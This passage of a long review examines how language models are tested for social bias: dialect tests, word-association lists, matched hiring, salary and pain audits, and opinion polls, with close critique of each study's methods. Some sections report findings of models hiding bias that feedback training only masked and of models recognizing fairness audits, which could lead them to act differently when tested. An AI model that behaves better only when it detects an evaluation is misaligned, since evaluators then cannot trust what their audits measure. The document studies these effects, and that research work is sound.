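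Together, these tests suggest that poor spelling and a general bias against dialects do not fully explain the result, though they may contribute. The evidence comes mostly from GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. The team did not repeat the comparisons with other dialects and garbled text on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

### The gap between overt and covert bias

To examine the effect of post-training with human ratings, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without such ratings, with GPT-3.5. They averaged the favorability of each model's top five adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 in the overt test, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 in the covert test, a change well within the margin of error. The gap between the two tests grew from about 0.9 to 2.1 points because overt bias decreased. In a separate comparison of models of different sizes, however, larger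 models showed more covert bias and less overt bias.

Hofmann and colleagues write that training with human feedback teaches models to conceal their racism. Their results support the plainer claim that training changed the models' responses to prompts that name a race and left their responses to dialect mostly unchanged. The comparison is also limited evidence about the training method, because it uses a single pair of commercial models that may differ in other ways. Even so, a developer who tested only with the word "Black" would have recorded a large improvement and missed the bias against people who write in AAE.

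### Newer models and other dialects

The bias against AAE persists in more recent models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 pairs of short texts with the same content in AAE and SAE. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text or its writer. On average, they called the AAE version professional in tone 77 percentage points less often, its writer educated 69 points less often, and its writer hireable 31 points less often. Yet the same models slightly favored applicants with names common among Black Americans.

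One could defend some of these answers as accurate predictions of how most American employers would hear the text. That defense is weaker for intelligence, where 16 of the 19 models rated the AAE writer lower and the average gap was 18 points. The study's main weakness is its small number of texts, which the researcher constructed by systematically adding AAE features rather than collecting them from speakers. A few unnatural sentences could affect the results more than they would among 2,019 real tweets.

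In Germany, over 40 percent of people speak a regional dialect, and surveys find that others see dialect speakers as friendly but less educated. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. They had GPT-4o translate 350 passages from Wikipedia's dialect editions into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Each prompt described two writers, either by quoting a passage and its translation or by stating that one writes in dialect and the other in standard German.

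In the association task, the model assigned each of ten adjectives to one of the writers. The score is 1 if every adjective goes to the writer the stereotype predicts, 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if the stereotype is completely reversed. When GPT-5 Mini read the passages, it scored 1.0 for lack of education. In the decision task, it wrote a short profile of each writer and then matched them with jobs, homes or other options. For education, a stereotyped choice would be to send the dialect writer to a stall hiring farmworkers and the other writer to one hiring psychiatrists. The model scored 0.91 for education, which means it made the stereotyped choice about 95 percent of the time.

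A model that links dialect with rural life has learned something partly true, since dialect speakers are more common in the countryside, but it may still choose the wrong home for an individual. The results for friendliness, the only favorable trait in the study, are harder to excuse. Surveys find that Germans consider dialect speakers friendly, yet in 9 of the 14 cases with a clear result in the association task, models linked dialect with unfriendly adjectives. In the decision task, the same models mostly followed the favorable human stereotype. An association score can therefore point in the opposite direction from a decision about the same trait.

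Bui and colleagues also compared dialect passages with garbled standard German. For every trait except friendliness, all the models showed more bias against the dialect than against the garbled text, although the difference was not statistically significant for some models and traits. The passages may not represent everyday use, because people mostly speak these dialects and few write encyclopedia articles in them.

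### Rating texts side by side

Employers rarely judge an application in isolation. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested whether comparison affects dialect bias, using the 2,019 tweet pairs from Hofmann and colleagues' study. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. The models saw the tweets either one at a time or with both versions together.

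They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which here is the average gap between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. If the SAE version scores half a point higher on average and the gaps have a standard deviation of one point, d is 0.5, conventionally considered a medium effect. When the models rated tweets separately, d for articulateness ranged from 0.59 to 0.69 in favor of SAE, while d for determination was below 0.2.

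Side-by-side rating widened most of the gaps, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect grew by about half. The pattern was less consistent in other versions of Llama. Unlike the German test, this one let the models give both tweets the same rating. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, so showing them together gave a model an especially good chance to detect that only the dialect differed.

The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, training it further to give each AAE tweet the same ratings it had originally given the SAE version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half the traits and grew for others. The results for side-by-side rating were also mixed, so training on one format did not reliably carry over to the other. Kondapally and colleagues give conflicting lists of the traits that improved, which makes it hard to be more specific. Instructing the model to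 rate fairly reduced bias in several cases, but the effect varied from run to run.

### When naming the dialect increases bias

Hofmann and colleagues found much less bias when they named a group than when they only signaled it, but the two later studies found that an explicit label can make bias worse. In the German association task, 44 of 60 comparisons showed a clear difference between naming a dialect and quoting it, and naming produced more bias in 70 percent of those. In the decision task, 52 comparisons showed a clear difference, and naming produced more bias in 88 percent of those.

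For AAE, the effect of naming the dialect depends on the rating format. Naming it increased the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini in side-by-side rating, but reduced them for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama in separate rating. Kondapally and colleagues therefore overstate this result when they write in their discussion that naming the dialect intensifies bias across all models and traits.

Both teams present their findings as contrary to earlier work, but they named dialects, while Hofmann and colleagues named racial groups ("Black" and "White"). A model may respond favorably to "Black people" and still respond unfavorably to "a writer of Bavarian dialect" or "a tweet in AAE". No one has yet shown that naming a race produces more bias in newer models than the dialect does, so the studies are compatible. But they rule out the assumption that models are safe whenever a prompt describes a person's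 background openly.

### From reaction times to word lists

The Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published in 1998, measures how quickly people sort words. In one round, a person presses one key for flowers and pleasant words and another for insects and unpleasant words. In the next round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words. Most people are slower in the second round, which suggests that they associate flowers with pleasant things. Researchers then replace flowers and insects with social groups. Many people who support equality are faster when unpleasant words share a key with a marginalized group.

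Computer scientists later looked for similar associations in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Suppose "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.5 to a set of male words and 0.3 to a set of female words. The difference, 0.2, measures how much more closely "engineer" is associated with the male words. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues showed that embeddings made from ordinary text reproduce many of the associations that the human test detects.

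This method is harder to apply to current chatbots. Companies often keep a model's internal numbers secret, and post-training can change what a model writes in ways that the embeddings do not reveal. Bai and colleagues therefore designed a test that needs only the model's answers. They give it two names or group labels and a shuffled list of words, and ask it to write one of the two after each word. The score is:

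score = (share of group A's words that fit the stereotype of A) + (share of group B's words that fit the stereotype of B) − 1

In one example, GPT-4 had to choose between "girl" and "boy" for 14 school subjects. It gave "girl" to five of the seven arts subjects, including literature and music, and to biology and chemistry. It gave "boy" to the other five sciences, and to philosophy and history. Each word went to seven subjects, five of which fit the stereotype, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 0 means no stereotype and 1 means a complete one.

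The printed formula differs from some of the paper's calculations. The formula divides by the number of words each group received, but an example with Julia and Ben divides by the number of words in each category. If the model gives Julia three of seven wedding words and Ben six of seven office words, the formula gives 0.35 and the example's method gives 0.29. The two methods agree when both groups receive the same number of words and usually differ only slightly otherwise, but anyone comparing scores between studies should check which method each one used.

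### Results for eight models

Bai and colleagues used over 33,000 prompts to test two versions of GPT, two of Claude and four smaller open models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found a clear bias for all the stereotypes except the two involving Asian and Hispanic names. For sexual orientation, the bias favored gay people. The effects were strongest for race. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Most of the larger models showed more bias than the two smallest.

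The team then built a decision task for each stereotype, like the choice between the two workshops. The models again showed a clear bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the bias was weaker on average than in the word lists. They refused to answer 20 percent of the decision prompts, but none of the word lists. Post-training evidently taught the models to be careful with some decisions about people, but not with word lists that produce the same stereotypes.

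Asking about one person at a time reduced the bias but did not remove it. GPT-4 answered yes 91 percent of the time when asked whether a female student should study science, and 100 percent of the time when asked about the humanities. Across all the stereotypes, it agreed to give an unfavorable option to a member of a marginalized group about 85 percent of the time, and to someone outside such a group 59 percent. For favorable options, the figures were almost equal, at 97 and 93 percent. Like the ratings of tweets, these results suggest that comparison makes bias easier to detect, so a test that presents one person at a time may underestimate it.

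### Predicting behavior from the scores

Psychologists have long disputed whether the Implicit Association Test predicts how people treat others. In 2015, Frederick Oswald and colleagues, who had pooled studies of the question, described the test's link with ethnic and racial discrimination as having "small effect sizes of unknown societal significance". The test's defenders reply that associations depend on context and that researchers need indirect measures to study them. Researchers can give a model both a word list and a decision to make thousands of times, so a low correlation in people does not settle whether such a test predicts a model's decisions.

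Bai and colleagues did this with GPT-4. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. If the chance of such a decision were 50 percent at a score of 0, it would be 73 percent at a score of 1. The scores predicted decisions better than a measure based on embeddings did, but the team had to use embeddings from two other OpenAI models because OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4's.

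This link is probably weaker in practice. GPT-4 completed the word list and then made the decision in the same prompt, so its list was part of the input for the decision. A model that has just linked Julia with weddings may assign her the wedding workshop simply because that is consistent with its list. Bai and colleagues also designed each decision to match its word list, and they acknowledge that this may limit how well the result applies to real tasks. They recommend the test as a first sign of where to look for discrimination, which is a weaker claim than saying it predicts discrimination.

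### The effect of reasoning

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-list test with and without this reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias in the expected direction, and ran each test 50 times.

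| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The comparison for Claude is the most convincing, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models and may differ in ways besides reasoning. Llama had no reasoning setting, so the researchers only told it to think step by step.

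Apsel and Jones then tested words that are neutral in meaning but usually appear alongside positive or negative words. People speak of restoring peace and causing damage, for example, so "restore" has positive associations and "cause" has negative ones. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any of the models, so it doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it may apply values from post-training that concern race and gender but not ordinary verbs. The results for individual stereotypes fit this idea. The bias linking Black people with guilt, which is a widely condemned stereotype, fell most. The bias about "dark" and "light" skin hardly changed, and those two words have many innocent uses.

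They did not analyze the text of the models' reasoning, so they cannot tell whether the models recognized that they were being tested for bias and adjusted their answers. A low score may also be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. The reasoning model o3 had the lowest score in the table, yet it strongly sorted invented groups into different jobs in the hiring game by Wu and colleagues. The results don't contradict each other, because that game involved no existing stereotypes, but a developer who relied only on the word lists would have missed the problem.

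### "Implicit" bias and forced choices

In psychology, "implicit" often suggests that a bias is automatic, unintended or unconscious. Reaction times suit this idea because people have little control over differences of a fraction of a second. When a model writes "black" after "awful", however, the association is visible in its answer, and a person who gave the same answer would seem explicitly prejudiced. Bai and colleagues therefore use "implicit" only for associations that a test measures indirectly. They make no claim about what a model is aware of, and advise against comparing models' scores directly with people's.

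Some psychologists now think the human test measures regularities in a person's surroundings more than private prejudice. Apsel and Jones explain that people may link two ideas because they have often met them together, whether or not they endorse the link. This account fits language models fairly well, since they learn by predicting which words occur together. On this account, a high score is weaker evidence of hostility, but someone who loses an opportunity because of such an association is harmed just as much.

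The word lists also force the model to choose, which can exaggerate a weak preference. Suppose a model gives "Ben" a 51 percent probability after every office word and "Julia" the same probability after every wedding word. If the software always picks the more likely name, the score is 1, the same as for a model that is certain. The human test is better in this respect because a weak association produces only a small delay. The lists mix two obvious categories, and a model that gives one name to each category will score either 1 or −1. The format gave GPT-4 no way to express uncertainty, although Bai and colleagues describe its answers about race as showing no uncertainty.

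Forced choice cannot explain the direction of the results, however. The researchers shuffled the words and the order of the groups, so a model with no stereotype would be as likely to score −1 as 1, and its average over many prompts would be near 0. Models also favored SAE when rating tweets, even though they could give both texts equal ratings. The average score is therefore good evidence that a model leans one way, but poor evidence of how strongly it leans. Some real decisions also force a choice, as when an employer has one job and two qualified applicants.

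### Which prompts to test

The size of a measured bias also depends on the wording of the prompts. In the experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, agreement with the surveys fell steadily from 1933 to 2012 for seven of the nine wordings, and rose very slightly at the last step for the other two. Averaging over several wordings, as they and Bai and colleagues did, reduces the influence of any one peculiar phrase, but it cannot make the prompts representative of what people ask in practice.

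*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog at Columbia University, discusses an early version of the study by Bai and colleagues. It argues that a researcher can often find a set of prompts that produces a large effect, because there is no agreed population of prompts to sample from. Post-training adjusts a model's responses to certain kinds of input, and it would be surprising if no other input revealed the old associations. On this view, the word lists prove that biased output exists but do not measure how common it is.

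Jessica also argues that developers should not want to remove every association with a social group. More women than men do yoga, at least in Western countries, and a model without that association would describe the world less accurately. A model also needs information about stereotypes to recognize them, as Bai and colleagues agree. But a model can contain the information that most managers have been men without giving Ben the management workshop. The decision tasks test whether a model acts on such associations more directly than the word lists do.

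Jessica recommends that researchers focus on tasks that people are likely to give to models, such as summarizing and ranking job applications, and compare the results with those of people doing the same work. Researchers can sample prompts for these tasks from real applications and measure the harm directly as a difference in the ranking. A word list could still help them choose which groups and traits to include, with little effort.

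## Decision audits with matched applicants

Economists call an experiment with matched job applications a correspondence audit. Researchers now run these audits on language models, and recent models show far less bias in them than in tests based on dialect or word lists.

### What human employers do

The best-known audit is Bertrand and Mullainathan's (2004) *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. For most jobs they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés. They randomly picked one of each kind to carry a name common among African Americans, such as Lakisha Washington, and gave the other two white-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65 percent of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding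 names. A white-sounding name raised the chance of a callback about as much as eight more years of experience.

Employment statistics can't show whether employers discriminate, because employers know things about applicants that researchers don't. Sending actors to interviews doesn't fully solve the problem, since no two people are identical and actors who know the purpose of the study may behave differently. In a correspondence audit, researchers send out the same résumé under names that suggest different groups. Other differences even out over many applications, so only the names can explain a consistent gap in employers' responses.

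The experiment isolates the effect of a name, which is narrower than the effect of race. Some employers may not notice the name, and others may take it as a sign of social class. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively African American names in the birth records, but many people in a street survey did not recognize them as such, so the researchers dropped them. The experiment also measures only callbacks, which come several steps before a job or a wage.

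For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies. The companies contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0 percent of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Within each race, contact rates did not differ measurably between first names, which suggests that employers were reacting to race more than to the background associated with particular names.

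Discrimination varied widely between companies. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favored men and others favored women.

### Fourteen models in the employer's place

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on matched applicants. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair differed only in the name. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and decide, one candidate at a time, whether to offer a telephone interview, answering "yes" or "no".

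GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs, and those pairs contribute nothing to a gap. In 953 pairs only the white-named candidate received a "yes", and in 443 only the Black-named candidate did. The gap is therefore:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

If names had no effect, the 1,396 mixed pairs would split roughly evenly, like coin tosses, with about 698 on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

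χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

By chance alone, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time and 10.83 0.1 percent of the time. Because the four pairs for one job resemble each other, Gao and colleagues also calculated a margin of error that treats each job as a single unit, which runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

They write that the model's gap of 2.12 points exceeds the gap among human employers, which they give as 1.6 points after adjustment for employer and occupation. But it is practically the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues report as their main result. The situations also differ, because GPT-3.5 Turbo said "yes" to 91 percent of all candidates, while the companies contacted about 24 percent. At the model's high rate, this gap means it rejected about 8 percent of white-named candidates and 10 percent of Black-named ones.

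The table gives the results for all 14 models. A positive number means the model favored white-named or male candidates, and a negative number means it favored Black-named or female candidates. An asterisk marks gaps too small to distinguish from zero.

| Model | "Yes" answers in race test (%) | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
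| GPT-4o mini | 48 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13 | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58 | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
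| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

No model released after 2023 favored white-named candidates, and nine favored Black-named ones. Two of those nine results, for Gemini and Grok, are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men, while ten of the other twelve models favored women.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The later models do share a direction, but only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, represents the earlier generation. Gao and colleagues also suggest that one cause moved the race and gender gaps together, because the two gaps are correlated across models. That correlation is about 0.3 in their published figures but about −0.1 without GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the later models provide no support for a common cause.

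All gaps of this size also call for caution because the model gpt-oss-120b answered "yes" for 13 percent of candidates in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, although both tests used the same jobs and prompt. Gao and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is far larger than any gap in the table. It affects all groups in a test alike, so it need not distort the gaps, but it means something other than the applicants strongly influenced the answers.

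The audit tested plain models with a short prompt, and commercial screening products may behave differently. Courts may soon examine those products. Gao and colleagues cite a June 2026 ruling in which a federal judge in California required the software company Workday to face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

### How small a bias an audit can rule out

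Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five newer models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). The main experiment covered hiring, lending and emergency triage, with 12 basic applications in each field and 40 names. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, or ranked four applications, with ties allowed. The study responded to Martin Lukk's work on charitable aid, in which the same models had favored minority applicants in ratings but penalized some of them in rankings.

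Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups in three fields and three formats. With 36 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, about two should look significant by chance, so they applied a correction for multiple tests. None of the 36 differences was significant after the correction. In hiring, Black-named applicants scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, which would have been significant if it had been the only test. Qwen3.5 was the only model that Gao and colleagues had also tested, and its ratings were slightly higher for Black-named applicants here too, although not reliably.

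A finding of no difference means little if the study could not have detected one. To test whether their analysis could detect disparities, Vohra and Ravikiran planted some of known size in the triage rankings and ran it as usual. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but the margins of error around both estimates included zero. The analysis can detect large and medium disparities but can miss small ones.

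They also used equivalence tests, which check whether the data can exclude an effect as large as a margin chosen in advance. For rankings the margin was 0.067 positions, the largest disparity in Lukk's rankings. An applicant with that disadvantage would drop one place in about every 15 rankings. In hiring, the estimated difference between Black-named and white-named applicants was 0.008 positions, with a standard error of 0.027. The test uses a 90 percent confidence interval, which is 0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027, or −0.036 to 0.052. The whole interval lies between −0.067 and 0.067, so the data exclude a disparity as large as Lukk's. For lending and triage, the rankings were too imprecise to exclude it. The hiring result depends on extra data that the researchers collected after seeing that their first sample was too small.

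The order of the applications mattered about as much as the names. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between groups was 0.049. The margins of error are too wide to show which effect is really larger.

A side test in the study shows how easily unmatched applications can distort an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, one version seemed to lower the ratings of Black-named applicants by 0.32 points. They later discovered that their schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications. Under the original wording, these had an average rating of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for applications with white names. Among matched applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to −0.01 points.

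### Salaries

Two audits from November 2026 examined other decisions. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026), five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each of which had a male and a female version for six racial or ethnic groups, making twelve versions in all. Each model did this twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, estimates were 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions.

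The descriptions in the résumés contribute to that gap along with the names. The female version of one résumé described Mrs. Emily Walker as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the male version described Mr. Ryan Allen as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". To separate the two effects, the researchers took 300 résumés and paired both male and female names, titles and pronouns with both masculine and feminine descriptions. The masculine descriptions raised the estimate by 1.0 to 2.9 percent in all eight combinations of model and role. Male names, titles and pronouns raised it by 1.2 to 1.5 percent in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but raised it in only one of the four in the expert role.

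A model that favors women for interviews may still suggest lower pay for them. DeepSeek-V3.1 favored women by 2.12 points in the interview audit. The DeepSeek model in the salary audit, which may be a different version, set pay 1.5 percent higher for a male name, title and pronouns in the recruiter role. GPT-4o mini also favored women for interviews, but its salary estimates did not change measurably with name, title and pronouns once the descriptions were the same.

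Differences by race varied from model to model, and the design makes them hard to interpret. Each group's résumés mentioned different memberships, some of which could count as relevant experience. When four models had to identify an applicant's group, they recognized the Black, Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions almost every time but the white versions in only 8 percent of cases. In most of the other cases with white versions, they answered that they could not tell.

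### Pain treatment

American doctors have long undertreated pain in Black and other minority patients, and a model could learn to do the same from medical text. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on up to 56 invented cases. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to recommend or offer an opioid. The cases either stated the patient's race and sex explicitly or implied them only through a name.

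None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six remained significant after a weaker correction within a single model, and in all six the Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioids. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, the data ruled out any difference in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point. The opioid results were less precise and could not rule out a difference of 10 percentage points in how often the models offered opioids for 9 of 238 comparisons.

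Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when they sent the identical prompt again. Changing the patient's identity changed the answer only slightly more often, typically by half a percentage point. Without this baseline, a reader could mistake ordinary randomness for bias. Using a single name to represent a group can also mislead. Gemma 3 rated other patients' pain 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's, although both names stood for a white man.

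### When a neutral result means little

A model can treat groups equally because it barely evaluates anyone. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight AI platforms and found that several of those that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant work experience from irrelevant experience. In the pain audit, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave every patient the same pain rating within each of the first six cases, and it recommended the high dose in more than 90 percent of the clinician's cases. Its equal ratings are not a reason for a hospital to use it.

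But this can't explain most of the small gaps. In the pain audit, differences between the clinician's cases accounted for 79 to 99 percent of the variation in each model's ratings, so the models did respond to medical details. A sound audit needs a check like this, such as including some clearly unqualified applicants and confirming that the model rejects them.

### Why dialect shows more bias than names

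Keita and colleagues list earlier name audits in which models favored white over Hispanic applicants, or scored women higher and Black men lower. Recent name audits mostly find small or reversed gaps, whereas tests of dialect and association find large ones. Differences between models cannot fully explain this contrast, because Törnberg found both results in the same 19 models, which slightly favored names common among Black Americans but judged writers of African American English (AAE) much less hireable.

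One possible reason is that a name is a weak signal of race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names with dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels as signals that a user was Black or white. Across 14.8 million prompts, users asked three models for medical, legal or salary advice. The average answers often differed by race when the signal was dialect or a label, though not always in the same direction, and hardly differed when it was a name or an earlier conversation.

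Tonneau and colleagues also measured how each signal of race changed the answers from one prompt to the next. The changes for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the kind of signal was the same, but the correlation was only about 0.66 between two different signals for the same race. The way a prompt signaled race therefore affected the answers more than which race it signaled.

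If names are a weak signal, that can explain why a gap is small, but not why it is reversed. If models ignored names, the gaps would be close to zero, but Llama 3.1 8B favored Black-named candidates by 3 points. The amount of other information also matters, because the years of education and work on a résumé can outweigh a name, while a single tweet gives a model little else to go on. No study here tests this directly, but researchers could remove details from the applications step by step and measure whether the gap grows.

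Unlike changing the name on an application, changing the dialect also alters the wording, so a model may penalize AAE partly because it departs from formal written English. Tonneau and colleagues identify such features of the language as one cause of the inconsistent results. Name audits measure how a model treats people whose names suggest that they are Black, while dialect tests measure how it treats people who write in AAE. These overlap only partly, so a model that passes a name audit can still harm Black applicants who write in AAE.

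Post-training may have targeted questions like those in name audits. Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was less biased than GPT-3 when prompts named a race, but not when prompts were in dialect. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, looked for the same weakness by hiding identity in a logic puzzle. Models decided everyday moral dilemmas in which a person's race and gender were either labeled or had to be worked out from clues. When the label was hidden, the rate of decisions that turned against the person rose by 4.4 percentage points, even though nearly all the models solved more than 93 percent of the hardest puzzles.

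Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models behave fairly when a question looks like a fairness test. But average treatment became less favorable for every racial group and gender in the study, including white people and men, so most of the shift is not discrimination between groups. Solving a puzzle may also disturb a model's judgment in other ways.

The direction of bias can also depend on context. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive wording in job advertisements led models to favor non-white candidates over white ones, while wording about cultural fit put non-white candidates at a disadvantage. One would expect this if post-training had taught models to correct for bias only in some contexts, but the study doesn't compare models before and after that training.

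### Whether models recognize the test

A model that recognizes an audit might behave better than usual. To test whether models recognize audits, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked its purpose. When four applications were identical except for names from four racial groups, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list every time, and gave a similar answer in their own words 89 percent of the time.

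The models also tied all the applications in these sets. They did the same when applications differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, and described those sets as fairness tests just as often, so the ties are not evidence of caution about race in particular. Since the instructions allowed ties, equal ranks were correct for otherwise identical applications, and such sets can't be used to tell whether the models are biased.

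In other sets, the researchers disguised the test by using four applications of different quality. When given the list, the models called 70 percent of these sets fairness tests, but they said the same of 74 percent of sets that contained no comparison between groups, so the list itself evidently suggested the answer. When the models answered in their own words, they described only 2 percent of the disguised sets as fairness tests, and practically none of the requests with a single application.

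Test recognition is therefore unlikely to explain the small gaps in ratings of single applications, unless models detect tests without reporting it. It could matter more in audits that present identical applications together. Auditors can make recognition less likely by varying the quality of the applications, as it varies among real applicants.

The word lists of Bai and colleagues forced models to choose, which can exaggerate a slight preference, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. This difference explains some of the contrast between their results. It cannot explain the results for dialect, because models also rated African American English lower when they could give every text the same rating.

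The difference between names and dialect has the strongest support of these explanations, because it fits both the experiments by Tonneau and colleagues and Törnberg's results within the same models. Post-training is a plausible cause of the reversed gaps, but the evidence for it is indirect.

### The reversal and the evidence from checkpoints

Yahia and colleagues concluded from saved checkpoints that post-training leaves a model's bias largely unchanged. Gao and colleagues suggest instead that post-training turned a preference for white-named candidates into a preference for Black-named ones. However, they compared finished models, which differ in pretraining text and size as well as post-training. Part of the reversal could therefore have arisen in pretraining, for instance from text that earlier chat models wrote.

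Both conclusions can also be true, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a stereotype learned in pretraining lowers the odds of a "yes" for a Black-named candidate by 10 percent, and post-training then raises them by 15 percent by making the model more favorable in decisions about people from minorities. The combined effect is 0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035, a slight advantage for the Black-named candidate. A test that compares the probabilities of two prewritten sentences doesn't involve such a decision, so it would still detect the full original stereotype.

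The stories about workers that Gadhia and colleagues studied fit this account, because post-training raised the share of women among the characters but left the ranking of occupations stereotypical. The audits by Vohra and Ravikiran and by Young and Matthews fit it less well. They found differences close to zero, which this account can explain only if the correction cancels the stereotype almost exactly in many different models. A simpler explanation for those tasks is that a name has little influence when an application or medical case contains so much other information.

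Researchers could test these explanations on a model such as Olmo 3, whose developers have published its checkpoints. They would give the same matched applications to the base model and to the checkpoint after each step of post-training, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This comparison is possible even if the base model does not answer questions reliably. If the gap between names reversed during post-training while the scores on sentence pairs stayed the same, the two conclusions would be compatible. Adding cover letters in AAE to the same applications would show whether post-training changes the treatment of names but not of dialect.

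## Surveys of models and of people: whose views count

In a hiring audit, matched applicants should get the same answer. Questions about abortion or the role of religion have no such clear standard because people disagree about them, so researchers give models opinion polls and check whose answers the models' answers most resemble. They also survey people about which model outputs are harmful, and those results again depend on whose answers count.

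### Putting opinion polls to models

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer letter as the next token, rather than a single answer. They set aside the option to refuse and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one. They could then compare this distribution with the answers of the American public as a whole and of 60 groups within it.

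For the comparison they used the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into another. Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of people choose them. A model puts all its probability on the second answer. To match it, 40 percent of the people would have to move one step, 20 percent one step and 10 percent two steps, which makes 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8 steps on average. The largest possible distance is three steps, so:

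alignment = 1 − 0.8 / 3 = 0.73

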